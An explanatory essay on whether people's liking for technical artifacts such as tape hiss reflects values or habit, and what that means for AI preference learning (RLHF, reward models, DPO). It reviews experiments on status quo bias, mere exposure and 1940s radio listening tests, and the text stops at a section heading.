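# Telling Human Values from Habits Formed by Old Technology

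## What the question is and how AI systems learn preferences

Recording and printing technologies leave marks on what they carry. Magnetic tape adds hiss, metal type dents the paper, and cinema's 24 frames a second give movement a particular look. Engineers worked for decades to remove such marks, but many people turned out to like them. This matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because developers train many AI systems on people's choices, and these systems learn that preference too. Their designers then have to decide whether the preference reflects something people care about or a habit formed by old equipment.

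Suppose a woman owns a cassette of her grandfather telling stories in 1978. She asks an AI system to clean it up, and it returns a file with no hiss or hum. She plays the file twice and goes back to the cassette. When her brother asks why, she can only say that the clean version sounds wrong.

The cleaning may simply have damaged the voice. In *AuraSE*, a paper on a speech-cleaning model, Shen, Qian and colleagues (2026) warn that generative cleaners can produce fluent audio while changing the words or the speaker's voice. In training their model, they gave sound quality a weight of 40% and fidelity to the words and the speaker a combined 60%. Restorers knew of this danger long before AI. In *Ward Marston: Audio Resurrectionist*, Barrymore Laurence Scherer (2005) likened removing too much surface noise from old shellac discs to over-cleaning an old master painting until the detail goes. In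 Video Consortium's *AI Unbiased*, a listener who compared a raw voice recording with an AI-cleaned version found that the AI had removed all the noise and some of the voice's high frequencies.

One way to check is to mix the original hiss back into the cleaned file. If the file still sounds wrong to her, lost detail is the more likely cause, and her reaction is poor evidence that she likes hiss. If it sounds right again, the hiss improves the recording for her, but we would still need to find out how.

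### Four terms

A *preference* here is a disposition to choose or rate one option above another, whatever its cause. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) compares several ways researchers study preferences: economists often infer them from choices, other researchers ask people directly, and psychologists also look at liking and disliking.

A *value* is something a person cares about and would still stand by after learning the relevant facts and reflecting. The woman plainly prefers the hissy version, but it is unclear whether she values the hiss. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences out of values and reasons, so a list of preferences is a poor substitute for the values behind them. This definition of value has a weakness, though, because conditions such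 as full information and calm reflection already express a preference about how a person ought to decide. Franklin and colleagues point this out, and add that some people feel their true preferences come out in the more emotional parts of life. The woman, for example, might say that she doesn't want to reason about her grandfather's tape.

A *technical artifact* is a feature that a technology leaves in its products because of its limits. Sound archivists make a similar distinction. *The Safeguarding of the Audio Heritage* (Boston, Brock-Nannestad and colleagues, 2005) separates the intended signal from unintended noise and distortion, which it attributes either to the limits of historical technology or to later mishandling and poor storage. Under the definition above, tape hiss is a technical artifact, but the click from a scratch is not, because it comes from later damage.

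*Habituation* here means coming to like or expect a feature through repeated contact with it. Psychologists more often use the word for a response that weakens with repetition.

### Five explanations for liking an artifact

Habituation would easily explain the woman's preference for the cassette. She has heard this tape for most of her life, and to her the hiss is part of the recording. Psychologists describe two related tendencies, the mere-exposure effect (people grow to like things they meet repeatedly) and status quo bias (people favour whatever option already exists). If habituation is the cause, the preference should be stronger in people who grew up with tape than in people who did not, and it should fade in someone who listens to the clean file for a few months.

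The hiss might also give her a real perceptual benefit. A low, steady noise could fill the gaps between sentences, so the voice seems to come from a room instead of starting out of dead silence. The listener in the Video Consortium test said much the same about room tone, the faint background sound of a space. People who have never owned a cassette should get this benefit too, even if they don't know which version they are hearing. It might also show up in a task, for instance as less fatigue after an hour of listening.

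Masking is easy to confuse with a perceptual benefit. In masking, the hiss covers another defect, such as a clumsy edit or a distorted consonant, and she likes the hiss because it keeps her from hearing that defect. Repairing the defect should therefore end her preference for the hiss. Masking also complicates the check described above, since she may like hiss mixed into a badly cleaned file only because it hides the damage.

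She may also like the hiss for what it means to her. It may remind her of the kitchen in 1978 and her grandfather pressing the button. Besides memory, meaning can come from craft and provenance, as when a reader likes the dent in a printed page as the trace of a printer's work. In a diary entry of 19 December 1995, reprinted in Diaries of Note's *the sound of failure* (2023), the musician Brian Eno predicted that whatever people find ugly in a new medium "will surely become its signature". Part of his reason was that grainy film excites viewers because the events seem too momentous for the medium. To test whether her liking depends on what she believes about the sound, a researcher could play her the same hiss, tell her that software generated it, and see whether she still wants it. If she doesn't, she was responding to where the sound came from.

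Finally, she may be reluctant to switch for reasons that have little to do with sound. Perhaps she owns forty more cassettes and one clean file would seem out of place among them, or she knows by heart where on the tape each story begins. Franklin and colleagues note that people on average prefer activities that come easily to them, and the objects that go with those activities. Cleaning all forty tapes and indexing the stories would test this explanation. If she then switches happily, these were her reasons for keeping the tape. The explanation also predicts that people with no tape collection would choose the clean version from the start.

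A liking can have several of these causes at once, and people rarely distinguish between them when they describe it. In Hi-Fi+'s *music interview bringing jack mcduff back to life*, about the restoration of old recordings by the organist Jack McDuff, the interviewer suggests that the team left noise in to avoid losing "the soul or the live feel", and the interviewee agrees. A liking for that "soul" could come from habit, from meaning or from a real benefit to the ear. The causes can also change. A liking that began as habit may take on meaning once the technology is gone and its sound has come to represent a period.

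The five explanations don't divide neatly into values and habits. Someone may know that habit made them love tape hiss and still stand by that love, and a sentimental attachment may disappear after a little thought. If the cause is masking or switching cost, the woman cares about clear speech or an orderly collection, and a better tool could give her that without the hiss. The right response from an AI system therefore depends on the cause, so the following sections test the five explanations against experiments, blind comparisons and records of what people bought.

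### How a system learns from choices

Preference learning means training an AI system on people's choices or ratings so that it predicts and serves what they prefer. The data are usually paired comparisons. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed contractors pairs of clips, each a second or two long, of a simulated robot or a video game. Contractors chose the better clip, rated the two equal, or said they could not compare them. The researchers discarded the pairs that contractors could not compare and, for the rest, stored only the two clips and the verdict.

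To turn verdicts into something a machine can maximize, developers assume that every output has a hidden score, its *reward*, written r. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, ties rewards to choices:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is a logistic function of the difference in reward. If A and B have equal rewards, the model predicts that people choose A half the time. A difference of 1 in A's favour gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other. Adding 100 to both rewards leaves every prediction the same, because only the difference matters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the field by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), states that paired comparisons can identify only differences in reward.

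People cannot compare every possible output, so developers train a *reward model*, a neural network that estimates r for outputs nobody has judged. They typically take a language model, replace its last layer with one that produces a single number, and adjust the network until it assigns high probability to the choices people made. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that the result is a proxy fitted to comparisons and should not be treated as an absolute measure.

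*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, uses the reward model to train another model. The standard recipe comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, who applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3:

1. Contractors write good answers to a set of prompts, and the language model learns to imitate them.
2. Contractors rank between four and nine of the model's own answers to each prompt. The developers break each ranking into pairs and fit a reward model to the pairs.
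3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for straying too far from the model of step 1 limits how far the language model can exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Ouyang and colleagues employed about 40 contractors and acknowledged that their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a specific group of people, which is narrower than "human values".

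Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) groups RLHF with related methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the preference pairs themselves, without a separate reward model. Developers now use such methods on sound as well as text. In *Aligning Generative Speech Enhancement with Perceptual Feedback*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2025) applied DPO to a model that removes noise from speech. For each noisy recording, they sampled 32 cleaned versions and scored them with UTMOS, a network that predicts listeners' ratings, then treated the top four as preferred and the bottom four as rejected. The tool that removed the hiss from the grandfather's tape may therefore have already learned preferences, based on predicted ratings from people who never heard the tape.

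### What the data leave out

Suppose 100 people compare a hissy recording, A, with a clean one, B, and 73 choose A. The reward gap that best fits those choices is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 1.0. Now suppose two groups both split 73 to 27, but for quite different reasons.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chose A out of habit | 70 | 8 |
| Chose A for what the hiss means to them | 3 | 65 |
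| Chose B | 27 | 27 |
| Entries in the dataset | A won 73, B won 27 | A won 73, B won 27 |
| Fitted reward gap | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The first two rows exist only in the listeners' heads. A developer who receives the last two cannot tell the groups apart, and the reward model is the same for each group.

Real preference labels can also leave the reason for a choice unclear. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's judgments on chatbot answers. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a current source. The user preferred the longer answer. They might have chosen it for the name, the caution or the length, and the label would be the same in each case.

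Two refinements to preference learning do not separate values from habits. Christiano and colleagues allowed for a 10% chance that a person answers at random. This accounts for slips, which can favor either option, but a habit biases choices in the same direction every time, so the learned reward still reflects it. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors attach extra labels to outputs, such as whether an answer invented facts or gave harmful advice. None of those labels covered how a contractor came to like a style, and they trained the reward model only on the rankings. Whether a better analysis of choices could recover their causes is a separate problem.

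Training can also exaggerate a majority preference. Suppose a model starts out keeping the hiss half the time, and its reward for keeping the hiss is 1 higher than for removing it. Under the standard RLHF objective, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of keeping the hiss by exp(1/τ), where τ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With τ at 1, the model keeps the hiss 73% of the time, matching the share of raters who preferred it. With τ at 0.25, it keeps the hiss 98% of the time, even though 27% of raters preferred clean speech.

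### Two ways to be wrong

A system that treats every such preference as a habit will erase things people care about. In August 2025 YouTube confirmed that, without telling creators, it had been using software to unblur and denoise selected Shorts, its short videos. In SiliconANGLE's *YouTube tests AI edits on Shorts without disclosure, sparking creator backlash* (2025), Mr. Bravo, a creator known for grain like that of VHS tape, said the edits had stripped out the aesthetic choices that defined his work. The grain was deliberate, which a denoiser could not detect. Part of the anger was about consent. TechRadar's *YouTube admits it's been enhancing videos behind the scenes with machine learning* found creators more upset by the secrecy than by the particular tools. Defaults like this can be applied widely. Bloomberg's *YouTube to Use AI to Sharpen Millions of Lower-Resolution Videos* (2025)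 reported that October that YouTube had announced AI sharpening for many videos uploaded at resolutions below 1080p.

Erasure does the least harm when someone has kept the original. In an engineering report in the archive of the journal eContact!, Michael Gerzon responded to news that archives were destroying master recordings after digitizing them. He argued that the masters hold information that current equipment cannot recover but future equipment might, so destroying them makes today's idea of a clean copy permanent.

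The opposite mistake is to treat every liking as a value, which preserves likings that arose by accident. A system trained on the 73 listeners would keep the hiss in old recordings and might learn to add it to clean new ones. People who grew up with its output would find hiss normal and choose it, and their choices would train the next system. Franklin and colleagues describe a similar feedback loop in recommender systems, where behaviour shapes preference as well as the other way round. The hiss would cause daily difficulty for anyone who struggles to follow speech through noise. Erasure at least draws complaints, as YouTube discovered, but a liking that a system has helped to create shows up as good ratings, so a developer who watches only the ratings has no reason to investigate.

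## Experiments on familiarity and on the pull of the existing state

Psychologists and economists have tested two of the five explanations, habit and reluctance to switch. Their experiments use job offers, health plans, invented words and chocolate, and rarely anything like tape hiss. The advantage of these experiments is that the experimenter decides which option is familiar or already in place, so any extra support for that option must come from that status. Some of the support for hissy cassettes may have the same cause, but how much depends on the size of these effects, which varies a good deal.

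### Staying with what exists

Samuelson and Zeckhauser introduced the term *status quo bias* in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988). They gave questionnaires to 486 students, most of them in the first year of a business degree. Each question described a decision and came in several versions. In the neutral version of one question, the student has inherited money and picks one of four investments. In the status quo version, the student has inherited a portfolio already mostly invested in one of the four, is told that taxes and commissions on a move are insignificant, and must decide whether to move it. No student saw two versions of the same question, so the comparison is between groups.

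The question closest to a matter of taste was about the color of a new car. Given four colors under neutral wording, 22% of students chose red. When red was the status quo, 53% chose it, and when another color was, only 15% did. Across all the questions, Samuelson and Zeckhauser fitted two lines:

share when the option is the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83 × neutral share

share when another option is the status quo = 0.83 × neutral share

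An option that half the students would pick when no option is already in place is therefore picked by about 59% when it is the existing one. The less popular an option is, the more it gains from being in place. Support rises from 10% to 25% for an unpopular option, but only from 80% to 83% for a popular one.

In the earlier example, 73 of 100 listeners chose the hissy recording. If all of them already owned the hissy version, the first line implies that about 67 would have chosen it anyway, so the existing state accounts for roughly six of the choices. If only 25 had chosen it, about 10 would have done so without already owning it, and most of the apparent support would come from the hiss being there already. The lines describe choices about budgets and jobs, so they shouldn't be applied directly to sound. They do suggest that status quo bias alone can't easily explain a widely shared liking,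 though it could much more easily explain a minority one.

Hiss and grain also vary in degree, and the existing level can act as an anchor. Samuelson and Zeckhauser asked students to play a water commissioner dividing supplies between a town and its farmers during a drought. Students who read that the previous commissioner had given the town 100,000 acre-feet allocated it 153,000 on average. Those who read 200,000 allocated 183,000, and those who read 300,000 allocated 200,000. The average allocation therefore rose by about a quarter of the increase in the starting figure. A listener adjusting a noise dial to taste might likewise stop closer to where the dial started.

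These were imaginary decisions by students with no money at stake. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the questions with American online workers, 311 in the first round and 316 a year later, and registered their predictions in advance. They judged the original samples too small because the 1988 comparisons had, on average, a 57% chance of detecting effects of the size reported. The bias appeared again in three of the four questions. For a question about dividing a road-safety budget, the smallest effect in either round was 0.44 on Cohen's h, which measures the gap between two proportions. An h of 0.44 is about the gap between 25% and 46%. Effects ranged from 0.16 to 0.47 for the investments and from 0.27 to 0.75 for a choice between college jobs.

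The car color question mostly failed to show status quo bias. Red gained from being the status quo in the second round but not the first, and in the second round people chose silver blue less often when it was the status quo than when it was an alternative. As possible explanations, Xiao and colleagues suggest that a buyer can change the color just by asking the dealer, knows exactly what the change will bring, and probably already has firm tastes in color. The status quo was also only two days old, and the dealer had picked it. Their data could not test any of these explanations. Still, the one question about a sensory preference gave the weakest result, which is a reason not to assume that status quo bias explains every preference for an old sound or image.

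Samuelson and Zeckhauser also studied people's real choices of health insurance at Harvard University. In 1980, 62% of enrolled employees were in the Blue Cross plan, and several competing plans became available over the next few years. New employees chose from all the available plans and had no earlier Harvard plan to stay in, so they served as a control group for employees who had joined a plan before 1980.

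| Age in 1986 | New enrollees choosing Blue Cross | Pre-1980 enrollees in Blue Cross |
|---|---|---|
| 21–31 | 6.4% | 27.4% |
| 32–41 | 12.4% | 33.0% |
| 42–51 | 22.7% | 43.1% |
| 52–61 | 24.7% | 50.0% |

Older employees in both groups liked Blue Cross more, but at every age the long-standing members were at least 1.9 times as likely as the other group to have it. Only 3% to 4% of employees changed plans in a typical year.

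Retirement savings show why a low rate of switching does not by itself establish a bias. University staff in the TIAA and CREF funds could change once a year, at no cost, how they split new contributions between bonds and stocks, but only 28% of those surveyed had ever done so. Yet new and long-standing participants of the same age chose fairly similar splits, with the clearest differences among people over 50. If newcomers choose the same split as everyone else, long-standing participants may already have the split they want. Samuelson and Zeckhauser point out that the comparison can detect a bias only when newcomers' choices have shifted over time. Likewise, the fact that people with record collections keep playing records reveals little unless we also know what people without collections choose.

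### Good reasons to stay put

In 1985 Blue Cross introduced a cheaper plan that still let members choose their physician, and 466 people moved to it from the standard plan, far more than moved to any rival. Long-standing members may have wanted to keep their doctors, or they may have been willing to consider only an insurer they already knew. A researcher who counted all their inertia as bias would miss the first possibility.

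Samuelson and Zeckhauser accept that staying put is often rational. The losses from switching may outweigh the gains, as when a new computer system would not run the old programs. The alternative may be uncertain, so a family returns each summer to a resort it knows is decent. Comparing options also takes effort, and someone who compared them years ago can reasonably rely on the result. Samuelson and Zeckhauser call the remaining effect a bias because these reasons hardly applied in their questionnaires. Outside the questionnaires, it is harder to tell this bias from a rational choice to stay put.

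One of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's examples is open to dispute. A mining project in West Germany displaced a small town, and the government offered to rebuild it in a nearby valley. Planners proposed scores of layouts, and the residents picked one very similar to the old town, whose winding streets had grown up over centuries without a plan. Samuelson and Zeckhauser read this as a preference for the status quo over layouts that were presumably better. But "better" means more efficient, and the residents may have wanted streets they could recognize and neighbors in the same places, since the layout was the part of their town they could keep. The evidence fits either reading, because nobody asked the residents what they would choose for a town they had never lived in.

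In *Rationally Biased Learning*, De Lara (2017) proved that even an ideal learner can look biased toward the status quo. In the model, a person repeatedly chooses between a safe option and a risky one. The safe option always gives the same known payoff. The risky option gives either a high or a low payoff, with a fixed probability that the person does not know and can learn about only by choosing that option. The person starts with a guess about the probability, updates it by Bayes' rule after each risky choice, and maximizes expected payoff over a lifetime, with later payoffs counting for less.

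The best strategy for this problem uses the Gittins index, which measures how attractive the risky option is, including what the person might learn from it. The person tries the risky option as long as its index exceeds the safe payoff. If enough outcomes are bad, the index drops to that payoff or below, and the person switches to the safe option. They then learn nothing more about the risky option, so they never switch back. Someone following this strategy therefore switches at most once, and only just after a bad outcome.

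Suppose the woman with her grandfather's cassette values a good restoration at 10, the tape as it is at 8, and a botched restoration at 0. If she knew the chance of a botch, she should use the cleaning software whenever that chance was below (10 − 8)/(10 − 0), or 20%. She doesn't know it, so she has to learn by trying. De Lara shows that if she ever gives up, her estimate of the risk at that moment is at least 20%. The true risk might be 5%, in which case she would overestimate it without having made any error of reasoning, and would go on doing so because she no longer tries the software. The model assumes that the true risk stays fixed. If she knew that restoration software was improving, she would have a reason to try again every few years.

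A rational preference is therefore not necessarily a value. The woman in this example wants to hear her grandfather clearly, and she keeps the hiss because of a belief about software. If she switched after learning that botched restorations had become rare, that would show she never valued the hiss itself.

A researcher can remove the good reasons for not switching one at a time, by making the switch free, making it reversible, and letting people hear the result before they commit. The size of the change may also matter. *The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias*, which reports an economics experiment, concludes that dissimilarity between the options may be an important cause of the bias. The Harvard employees who moved to the cheaper Blue Cross plan fit that idea. If it carries over to sound, someone who rejects a fully cleaned tape might accept one with half the hiss removed, and comparing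 only the original with the fully cleaned tape would overstate how attached that person is to hiss.

### Does age itself make things better?

Tape hiss might now also attract people because it is old. The psychologists Scott Eidelman, Jennifer Pattershall and Christian Crandall tested whether people rate the same thing more highly when they believe it has existed for longer. The University of Arkansas paper *Longer is Better?* describes their five studies, each of which ruled out an explanation the previous one had left open.

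In the first study, students compared two degree requirements, one described as current and the other as a proposed change. The longer the current one had supposedly been in place, the better they rated it. Fear of losing something in the change could have produced this result, so the second study involved no choice. As Pacific Standard's *Lure of Tradition* reports, 91 students read that acupuncture had existed for 250, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 years, and the older they believed it was, the better they thought of it. That could be sensible, since a useless treatment might have fallen out of use, so the researchers next tested things whose quality should not depend on age: a painting, a live oak tree and a piece of chocolate.

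For the painting, 29 students saw the same picture by Max Beckmann, dated either 1905 or 2005, and those who read the earlier date found it more pleasing. This evidence is thin because a study with about 15 people in each group can reliably detect only a very large difference, around one standard deviation. The students may also have been responding to originality rather than age, since a near-abstract landscape would have been ahead of its time in 1905 but not in 2005. In that case, they were responding to what the previous section calls meaning.

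The chocolate study is harder to explain away. Everyone tasted the same brand, but half read that it had been on sale for 3 years and half for 73. The second group gave it higher ratings. Asked for their reasons, people named taste, texture, sweetness and smell, but no one mentioned how long the brand had existed. Those who thought the brand was old also said that taste had mattered more to their rating than the other group did. A developer who asks people why they like an artifact may therefore get misleading answers, because people can sincerely credit a liking to what they sense when a line of text has helped to produce it.

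Smiley and Fisher (2022), in *The Golden Age Is Behind Us*, asked whether people's attitudes to a thing depend on its age in general or on whether it existed before they were born. They ran four online studies with 2,454 adults. The first used aerogel, a very light solid that few people know. Participants who read that it was invented 15 years before they were born rated its effect on society more favorably than those who read that it was invented 15 years after. In the other studies, people's age when a real technology was invented strongly predicted their attitude to it.

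The experimental evidence for this finding is shaky. Wu (2025), in *Replication of Study 1 by Smiley & Fisher (2022, Psychological Science)*, repeated the aerogel study with 396 people. On a scale from −3 to 3, those who read that aerogel predated them rated it 1.15 on average, and the others rated it 1.04. The difference was 0.10 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 in the original, and was not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval, −0.10 to 0.30, includes both zero and the original estimate. The two samples were nearly equal in size, and a simple average of their results gives about 0.17. An effect that small would shift a few people in a close comparison, but it could not by itself produce a strong attachment to cassettes.

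Wu also found no relation between the participants' own ages and their ratings. The participants had only read about aerogel. If the strong pattern for real technologies is sound, it may come from years of use, which a date on a screen cannot reproduce.

### How repetition changes liking

The mere-exposure effect is the tendency to like something more through contact alone. Simply Psychology's *Mere Exposure Effect* lists three lines of evidence that the psychologist Robert Zajonc set out for it in 1968: word frequency and how people rate words, contact and attraction between people, and musical familiarity and liking. Correlations of this kind don't show which thing causes the other. People may like a word because they hear it often, or say it often because it names something pleasant.

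Zajonc therefore also controlled the exposure. He showed students invented words and Chinese-like characters, some once or twice and others as many as 25 times, then asked them to rate how good a meaning each one had. Different students saw different items most often, so nothing in a particular word or character could explain the result. Students still gave better ratings to the items they had seen more often. This is very direct evidence for habituation, because the items had no history, no use and no merit for students to discover.

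Robert Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis pooled experiments from the previous two decades and found an average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking. Squaring that correlation shows that exposure accounts for about 7% of the variation in ratings. Repetition clearly affects liking, but most of the variation comes from other factors.

In 2017 Montoya and colleagues looked at the shape of the relation, using 268 curves from 81 articles. Liking rose with exposure and then fell. A simple formula for such a curve is

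liking = a + bn − cn²

where n is the number of exposures and a, b and c are positive. Liking peaks at n = b/(2c). With b at 0.2 and c at 0.005, for example, it peaks after 20 exposures and is back where it started after 40. Simply Psychology adds that the rise is steepest over the first few exposures. Montoya and colleagues found the inverted U for visual material but not for sounds, so the curve offers no estimate of when, or whether, a listener should tire of hiss.

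Psychologists disagree about why repeated exposure makes people like things more. Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman (2004) trace aesthetic pleasure to fluency, the ease with which a person processes what they perceive. In their account, repetition makes an image easier to process, and that ease is pleasant. In support, they note that other ways of making an image easier to process, such as priming people with a related picture or word, also raise its aesthetic ratings. *Mere Exposure*, a short review in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, rejects fluency as an explanation and proposes a form of conditioning: each time people encounter something and nothing bad happens, they associate it a little more with safety. It also reports that the effect occurs even when people are unaware of having seen the stimulus.

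The two accounts predict different responses to tape hiss. If fluency causes the liking, years of playing cassettes should make any hissy recording easier to listen to, including one the person has never heard. If conditioning causes it, the liking should depend on what accompanied the hiss, and someone who knew it only from a dentist's waiting room might never come to like it.

### Impressionist paintings and Thomas Kinkade

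Unlike invented words, paintings have merits that people can notice. In a 2003 paper, the psychologist James Cutting compared people's preferences within pairs of similar French Impressionist paintings. He estimated how often people had seen each painting by counting its reproductions in books in the Cornell University library. Adults tended to prefer the more reproduced painting of a pair, whether or not they recognized it. Children's preferences did not follow the counts.

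One explanation is that publishers reproduce the better paintings and adults can see that they are better. Another is that adults like the paintings because they have seen them more often. To separate the two, Cutting showed paintings to students during an ordinary lecture course, for a couple of seconds each and without comment. The less reproduced paintings appeared about four times as often as the famous ones. By the end of the course, those few seconds of extra exposure had been enough to eliminate the usual preference for the famous paintings.

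Cutting's result could mean that repeated viewing itself creates liking, which would make the artistic canon a product of repetition. It could also mean that repeated viewing helps people notice what is good in a painting, because his lesser-known paintings were also good, many of them by the same artists. The philosophers Aaron Meskin, Mark Phelan, Margaret Moore and Matthew Kieran saw that the two explanations lead to different predictions about bad paintings. After repeated viewing, people should come to like a bad painting too if exposure alone creates liking, but should like it less if exposure reveals quality.

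*Mere Exposure to Bad Art* (2013) repeated the lecture-room design with paintings by Thomas Kinkade, a best-selling American painter of glowing cottages whom critics despised. It also included paintings by the Victorian artist John Everett Millais for comparison. The more often students had seen a Kinkade, the less they liked it, but their liking for the Millais paintings did not decline with exposure.

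We can split the effect of exposure into two parts. One part, f, is the gain from familiarity, which is the same for every painting. The other, q, depends on what a person finds in the painting by looking again. Cutting observed that f + q was positive for good paintings, which either part alone could produce. Meskin and colleagues observed that f + q was negative for Kinkade's paintings. Since f is positive, q must have been negative and larger in magnitude than f, so familiarity alone cannot explain the effect of exposure.

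Whether q measures quality is less certain. Kinkade's pictures are bright and easy to take in, so students may have reached the top of the inverted U sooner and grown bored. Students may also have learned from one another that admiring Kinkade was embarrassing. Repetition might intensify a person's existing reaction, turning a mild dislike into a strong one. Because all the bad paintings came from one artist, a reaction to his style would look the same as a reaction to poor quality. A version of the experiment with many bad painters in different styles would rule out some of these alternatives.

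The Kinkade result also complicates the use of newcomers as a control group. Like new Harvard employees, who had no attachment to an old plan, a listener who has never owned a cassette has no attachment to hiss. But that listener has also had no time to discover whatever hiss might add. If exposure can reveal quality, long-time listeners may be the better judges, and a difference between the two groups' preferences could reflect the long-time listeners' knowledge as easily as their habits.

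A better test would give listeners equal exposure to several artifacts, such as tape hiss, the hum of a badly grounded amplifier and the dropouts of a poor phone line. If familiarity alone explains liking, then liking for all three should rise by about the same amount. If liking rises for hiss but falls for dropouts, listeners are responding to something about hiss itself, perhaps a benefit to the ear. The listeners would need to have grown up with none of these sounds, because the experimenter would not have controlled their earlier exposure.

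### Features that people have lived with for decades

That history is the main obstacle to applying these findings. Laboratory exposures last seconds or minutes, and even the lecture-room studies lasted only one course, whereas someone who grew up with cassettes heard hiss for thousands of hours. No one can say where that person falls on a curve fitted to short experiments. If liking fell with every exposure beyond a few dozen, hardly anyone would still enjoy film grain, so either the curve flattens or it does not apply to background features.

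Hiss also differs from the stimuli in these experiments because people never heard it alone. Zajonc presented whole items repeatedly, whereas a cassette owner heard the same hiss behind hundreds of songs and voices, many of them chosen because the owner already loved them. The owner's liking for the music may have spread to the noise. Experimenters can prevent this by pairing stimuli at random, but a listener in 1978 chose what to play. People who couldn't stand hiss also had good reason to buy better equipment, so those who still use tape are a self-selected group.

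Comparing age groups does not solve the problem. Smiley and Fisher could assign an invention date to aerogel, but researchers cannot assign people to grow up with or without tape. People who grew up with tape are now older, with different memories and different record collections. They also tend to hear high frequencies less well, so a recording that sounds noisy to a 20-year-old may sound much less noisy to them. Any of these could cause a difference between generations.

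These experiments measure what people choose or how they rate it, but a value must also be something people keep after learning where it came from. Samuelson and Zeckhauser came close to testing this when they discussed the results with their students. Most readily accepted that people in general favor the status quo, but were slightly skeptical that they had done so themselves. A test of value would also show each person how the wording had affected their choice and then let them choose again.

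## Experiments that changed what people were used to hearing and reading

In the 1940s most people heard recorded and broadcast music through equipment that lost the deepest bass and the highest treble. A system's *frequency range* is the span from the lowest to the highest frequency it passes, measured in hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. Young adults can hear from about 20 to 20,000 Hz. Radios of the time passed little above 5,000 Hz, so cymbals and consonants such as "s" sounded duller than in life. When engineers built equipment that restored the missing treble, they found that many listeners preferred the old sound.

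They argued about the reason for more than a decade. The psychologist Roger Kirk settled part of the argument by controlling what students heard for several weeks. James Cutting later used a similar method with paintings.

### Radio listeners who preferred less treble

Chinn and Eisenberg (1945), in *Tonal-Range and Sound-Intensity Preferences of Broadcast Listeners*, tested 498 people at the American broadcaster CBS. They furnished a small studio with a rug and armchairs, hid the loudspeaker behind a thin curtain, and asked people to choose as they would at home. Each passage of music or speech lasted a minute and switched between two frequency ranges every ten seconds, so listeners heard each version three times before they chose. They could also say they had no preference.

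The narrow range stopped at about 5,000 Hz and matched a console radio of the day. The wide range ran to about 10,000 Hz, beyond nearly every home set, and a medium range lay between the two. These are the percentages when Chinn and Eisenberg compared narrow with wide at equal volume:

| Listeners and material | Narrow | Wide | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 radio listeners, classical music | 58 | 15 | 27 |
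| 20 professional musicians, classical music | 73 | 5 | 22 |
| 96 owners of FM radios, classical music | 59 | 28 | 13 |
| 105 radio listeners, male speech | 48 | 24 | 28 |
| 20 professional musicians, male speech | 40 | 48 | 12 |
| 123 radio listeners, popular music | 34 | 33 | 33 |

FM radio carried more treble than AM, so people who owned FM sets had some experience of wider sound. They still chose the narrow range for classical music by two to one, and the musicians chose it by more than fourteen to one. But listeners split evenly on popular music. The preferences were also rather weak. When Chinn and Eisenberg repeated a comparison with a second piece of classical music, the radio listeners gave the same answer only 58% of the time.

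At the end of each session, Chinn and Eisenberg explained what "low fidelity" and "high fidelity" meant, told people which version was which, and had them choose again. Most groups barely moved toward the wide range, or moved only because fewer people answered "no preference". The FM owners reversed their preference on classical music, with 55% now choosing wide and 31% narrow. Chinn and Eisenberg put this down to the prestige of the words "high fidelity". The result resembles that of the chocolate study, in which people gave higher ratings to a brand they believed was old. But the FM owners had bought their radios at least a year earlier, and some may have cared about hearing music as the musicians played it. For them, the label identified the version that came closer to that. The reversal could therefore reflect snobbery or a value that the blind test had hidden, and the votes are not enough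 to tell which.

Chinn and Eisenberg thought habit probably did not explain their main result. They pointed out that people hear wide-range speech all day in conversation, yet their listeners did not prefer it from a loudspeaker. Professional musicians, who had spent years among real instruments, liked wide-range music least of all the listeners. They admitted that this evidence was not conclusive, but leaned toward the view that narrow-range sound was simply more pleasant.

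### A live orchestra behind a filter

Harry Olson, who ran acoustics research at RCA Laboratories, ran the test without a loudspeaker. Radio Age's *Listening Tastes Tested* describes how he put a small dance orchestra in a room treated to sound like an average living room, separated from the audience by a partition that absorbed everything above 5,000 Hz. Olson could turn panels inside the partition to let the full sound through, so the audience compared a limited frequency range with the full one while hearing the instruments directly.

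Olson published the opposite results in 1947. Le Bel (1947) reports in *Psycho-Acoustical Aspects of Listener Preference Tests* that 69% of more than 1,000 listeners preferred the full range for popular music and 31% the filtered sound. For a semi-classical piece, the split was 66% to 34%. Listeners also preferred full-range speech, whether or not they knew the speaker's voice.

In the Bradley–Terry model described earlier, Olson's popular-music votes give the full range a reward 0.8 higher than the narrow range. Chinn and Eisenberg's classical votes, excluding people with no preference, give the narrow range a reward about 1.35 higher than the wide range. A reward model trained only on the frequency ranges and the votes would average these results, and its estimate would depend on how many votes came from each laboratory. It could not learn that the loudspeaker might matter.

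Olson also found that 75% of listeners between 30 and 40 preferred the full frequency range for popular music, compared with 59% of those between 14 and 20. He suggested that the younger group had heard more radios, phonographs and juke boxes than orchestras and had become conditioned to a restricted range. The result gives this explanation some support, because age-related hearing loss would have produced the opposite pattern. But most of the younger group also preferred the full range, so any such habit did not usually decide their choice.

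### What the missing treble was hiding

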